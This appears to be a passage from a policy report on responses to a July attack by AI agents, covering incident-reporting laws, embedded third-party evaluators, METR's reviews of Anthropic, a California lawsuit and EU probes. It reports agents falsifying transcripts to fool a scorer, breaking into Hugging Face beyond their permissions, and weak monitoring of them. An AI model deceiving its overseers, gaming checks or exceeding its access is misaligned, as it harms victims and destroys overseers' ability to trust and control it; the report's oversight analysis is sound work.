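The July attack may not count as a "critical safety incident" under California's narrow definition. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion in damage, and nobody reported anything like that after the attack. New York's final text closely follows California's.

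One part of the definition does not require physical harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator would have a reasonable case that this covers the July incident, because the agents falsified transcripts and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception. The case would not be certain, because OpenAI could answer that the agents were fooling a scorer and that their crude tests did not make a catastrophe more likely.

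Even if the laws had covered the attack, they would have done little to speed up disclosure. OpenAI discovered its role after the alert on July 19 and disclosed it on July 21, within both deadlines. The laws might have helped more if they had covered the earlier warning signs. A report on the June 27 alert would have been due in New York by June 30, eight days before the main message board began, and in California by July 12, the day after the agents broke into Hugging Face. But neither law clearly covers an agent that takes over a company's internal service without hurting anyone. California also keeps these reports out of public records, so Hugging Face would have learned of one only if officials had warned it.

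Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for choosing which models to cover based partly on the computing power used to train them. They would instead consider how independently an agent works, where people use it and what tools it has. A cheaply trained model with access to a bank's payment system can do more damage than an expensive one that can only answer questions. They also warn that the law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and that investigators have no reliable way to stop models from misleading them. The August investigators had a mild version of this last problem with their own AI helpers.

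### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Companies also began to host embedded assessors, the kind of outside evaluator Hobbhahn had recommended to the senators. His organisation, Apollo Research, argued for this partly because risks can depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. An evaluator who sees only a finished model cannot tell, for example, whether anyone at the company is reading the alerts.

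*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy institute GovAI, recommends that assessors start with three subjects: how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. OpenAI was weak in the first two areas in July. The paper also recommends that assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. The break-in at Hugging Face came 60 days after the first known note from an OpenAI agent, so a quarterly report could easily have come too late. GovAI also recommends a clear way for assessors to raise urgent concerns, which would probably have mattered more.

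METR published its own terms on October 14. They let a company redact non-public information from METR's report, but METR may disclose the redactions and say whether the report's conclusions depended significantly on the redacted material.

The next day, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. The six-person team can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave them office space and company computers. It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

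Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to study the unpublished information and report their conclusions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has first-hand experience of being attacked by an agent.

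Anthropic compared the METR team to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Those examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR's staff need Anthropic's permission, which the company could withdraw.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September 12 pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the commitment it had signed at the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

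### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR published two rounds of work on Anthropic that autumn, and comparing them shows what deeper access can do to a public report.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, October 20 | The internal version of one risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI research, November 5 | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

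The October review came out five days after Anthropic's announcement, but METR had begun it under the older arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's report. Their review therefore tests what outsiders can learn from a company's own account, but it is weak evidence about embedded access.

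They agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. That reassurance weakens with every new model. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

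Anthropic could have blocked this review and did not, which counts in its favour. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and Anthropic would have more reason to block a review that found a high risk.

METR tested deeper access in its November work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

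METR still used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

Evaluators with more access will often see more information that a company wants to keep secret, so their public reports may include a smaller share of the evidence they saw. Their conclusions may be better informed, but readers have to take more of them on trust.

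### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the July attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. Critics also pointed to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long been concerned about AI risk.

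METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to evaluate their models.

The reply about timing addresses only whether Christiano was on the board during the investigation, not how METR should handle the connection in its new work at OpenAI. METR could keep the investigator off that work or explain publicly why it has not. There is no evidence that the marriage influenced the August report, which contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' goals.

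Other critics asked why Anthropic and OpenAI relied on small nonprofits instead of established cybersecurity firms. The firms have more experience of responding to break-ins, and OpenAI did hire CrowdStrike to check some of its findings. But explaining why an AI model broke into a server is a different job from tracing how it got in. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, said many evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect questions such as how often models create software vulnerabilities. A large firm may also have other contracts with the company it is assessing, which METR's funding rules are meant to avoid. The best team for an incident like July's would probably include both kinds of organisation.

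### Evidence before audits

Cotra's call for public evidence also addresses doubts about evaluators. If evaluators only announced that a company was safe, outsiders could not tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Published evidence would also let companies copy each other's safety methods, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Scientists with less to gain from fast AI development could examine the evidence too.

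She thinks the August report came fairly close to this standard. The investigators described their methods in an appendix but did not publish their code or the instructions they gave their AI helpers. The November assessment of Anthropic fell much further short, though not by METR's choice.

Cotra's view conflicts with the proposal in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessors should try to prove or disprove a company's safety claims. She argues that the claims are too vague for that, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

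Whether Apollo or Cotra is right depends on the claim being checked. If a company says that monitors read the reasoning of every agent it runs, an embedded assessor can check this, and at OpenAI in July would have found it false for cybersecurity tests. If the company says that its models would never undermine human oversight, an assessor can only give an opinion, because researchers have no settled test for that. Apollo's method could begin immediately with claims that assessors can check, while Cotra's open-ended investigations make more sense for claims that have no settled test. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find.

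### California's lawsuit

On November 16, the day OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors, California sued the company over the July attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The warning signs in May and June support that claim, and would also support a negligence case if Hugging Face brought one. California may not need to show that OpenAI foresaw the exact attack, only that harm of that kind was likely enough that OpenAI should have guarded against it. If the case goes ahead, the state could also find out who restarted the tests and what they knew.

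Much of what the public knows about those warning signs comes from OpenAI's own technical report. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps engineers, because it shows what a company knew and when. Companies watching this case may decide to write less. Congress could limit the use of incident reports in lawsuits, as it has for reports on plane crashes, while leaving the underlying messages and logs available as evidence. Victims could still prove their case, and companies would have less reason to avoid writing honest reports.

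### The reported European investigations

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from December 4. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

Unlike the White House task force, the Commission has defined powers. Since August 2, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

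It is uncertain whether those powers apply to the July attack. The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the EU's AI Act. The argument is strongest for the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it, which is close to what METR wants for outside investigators. But the exemption is most likely to protect the unreleased model, which those experts would learn the most from.
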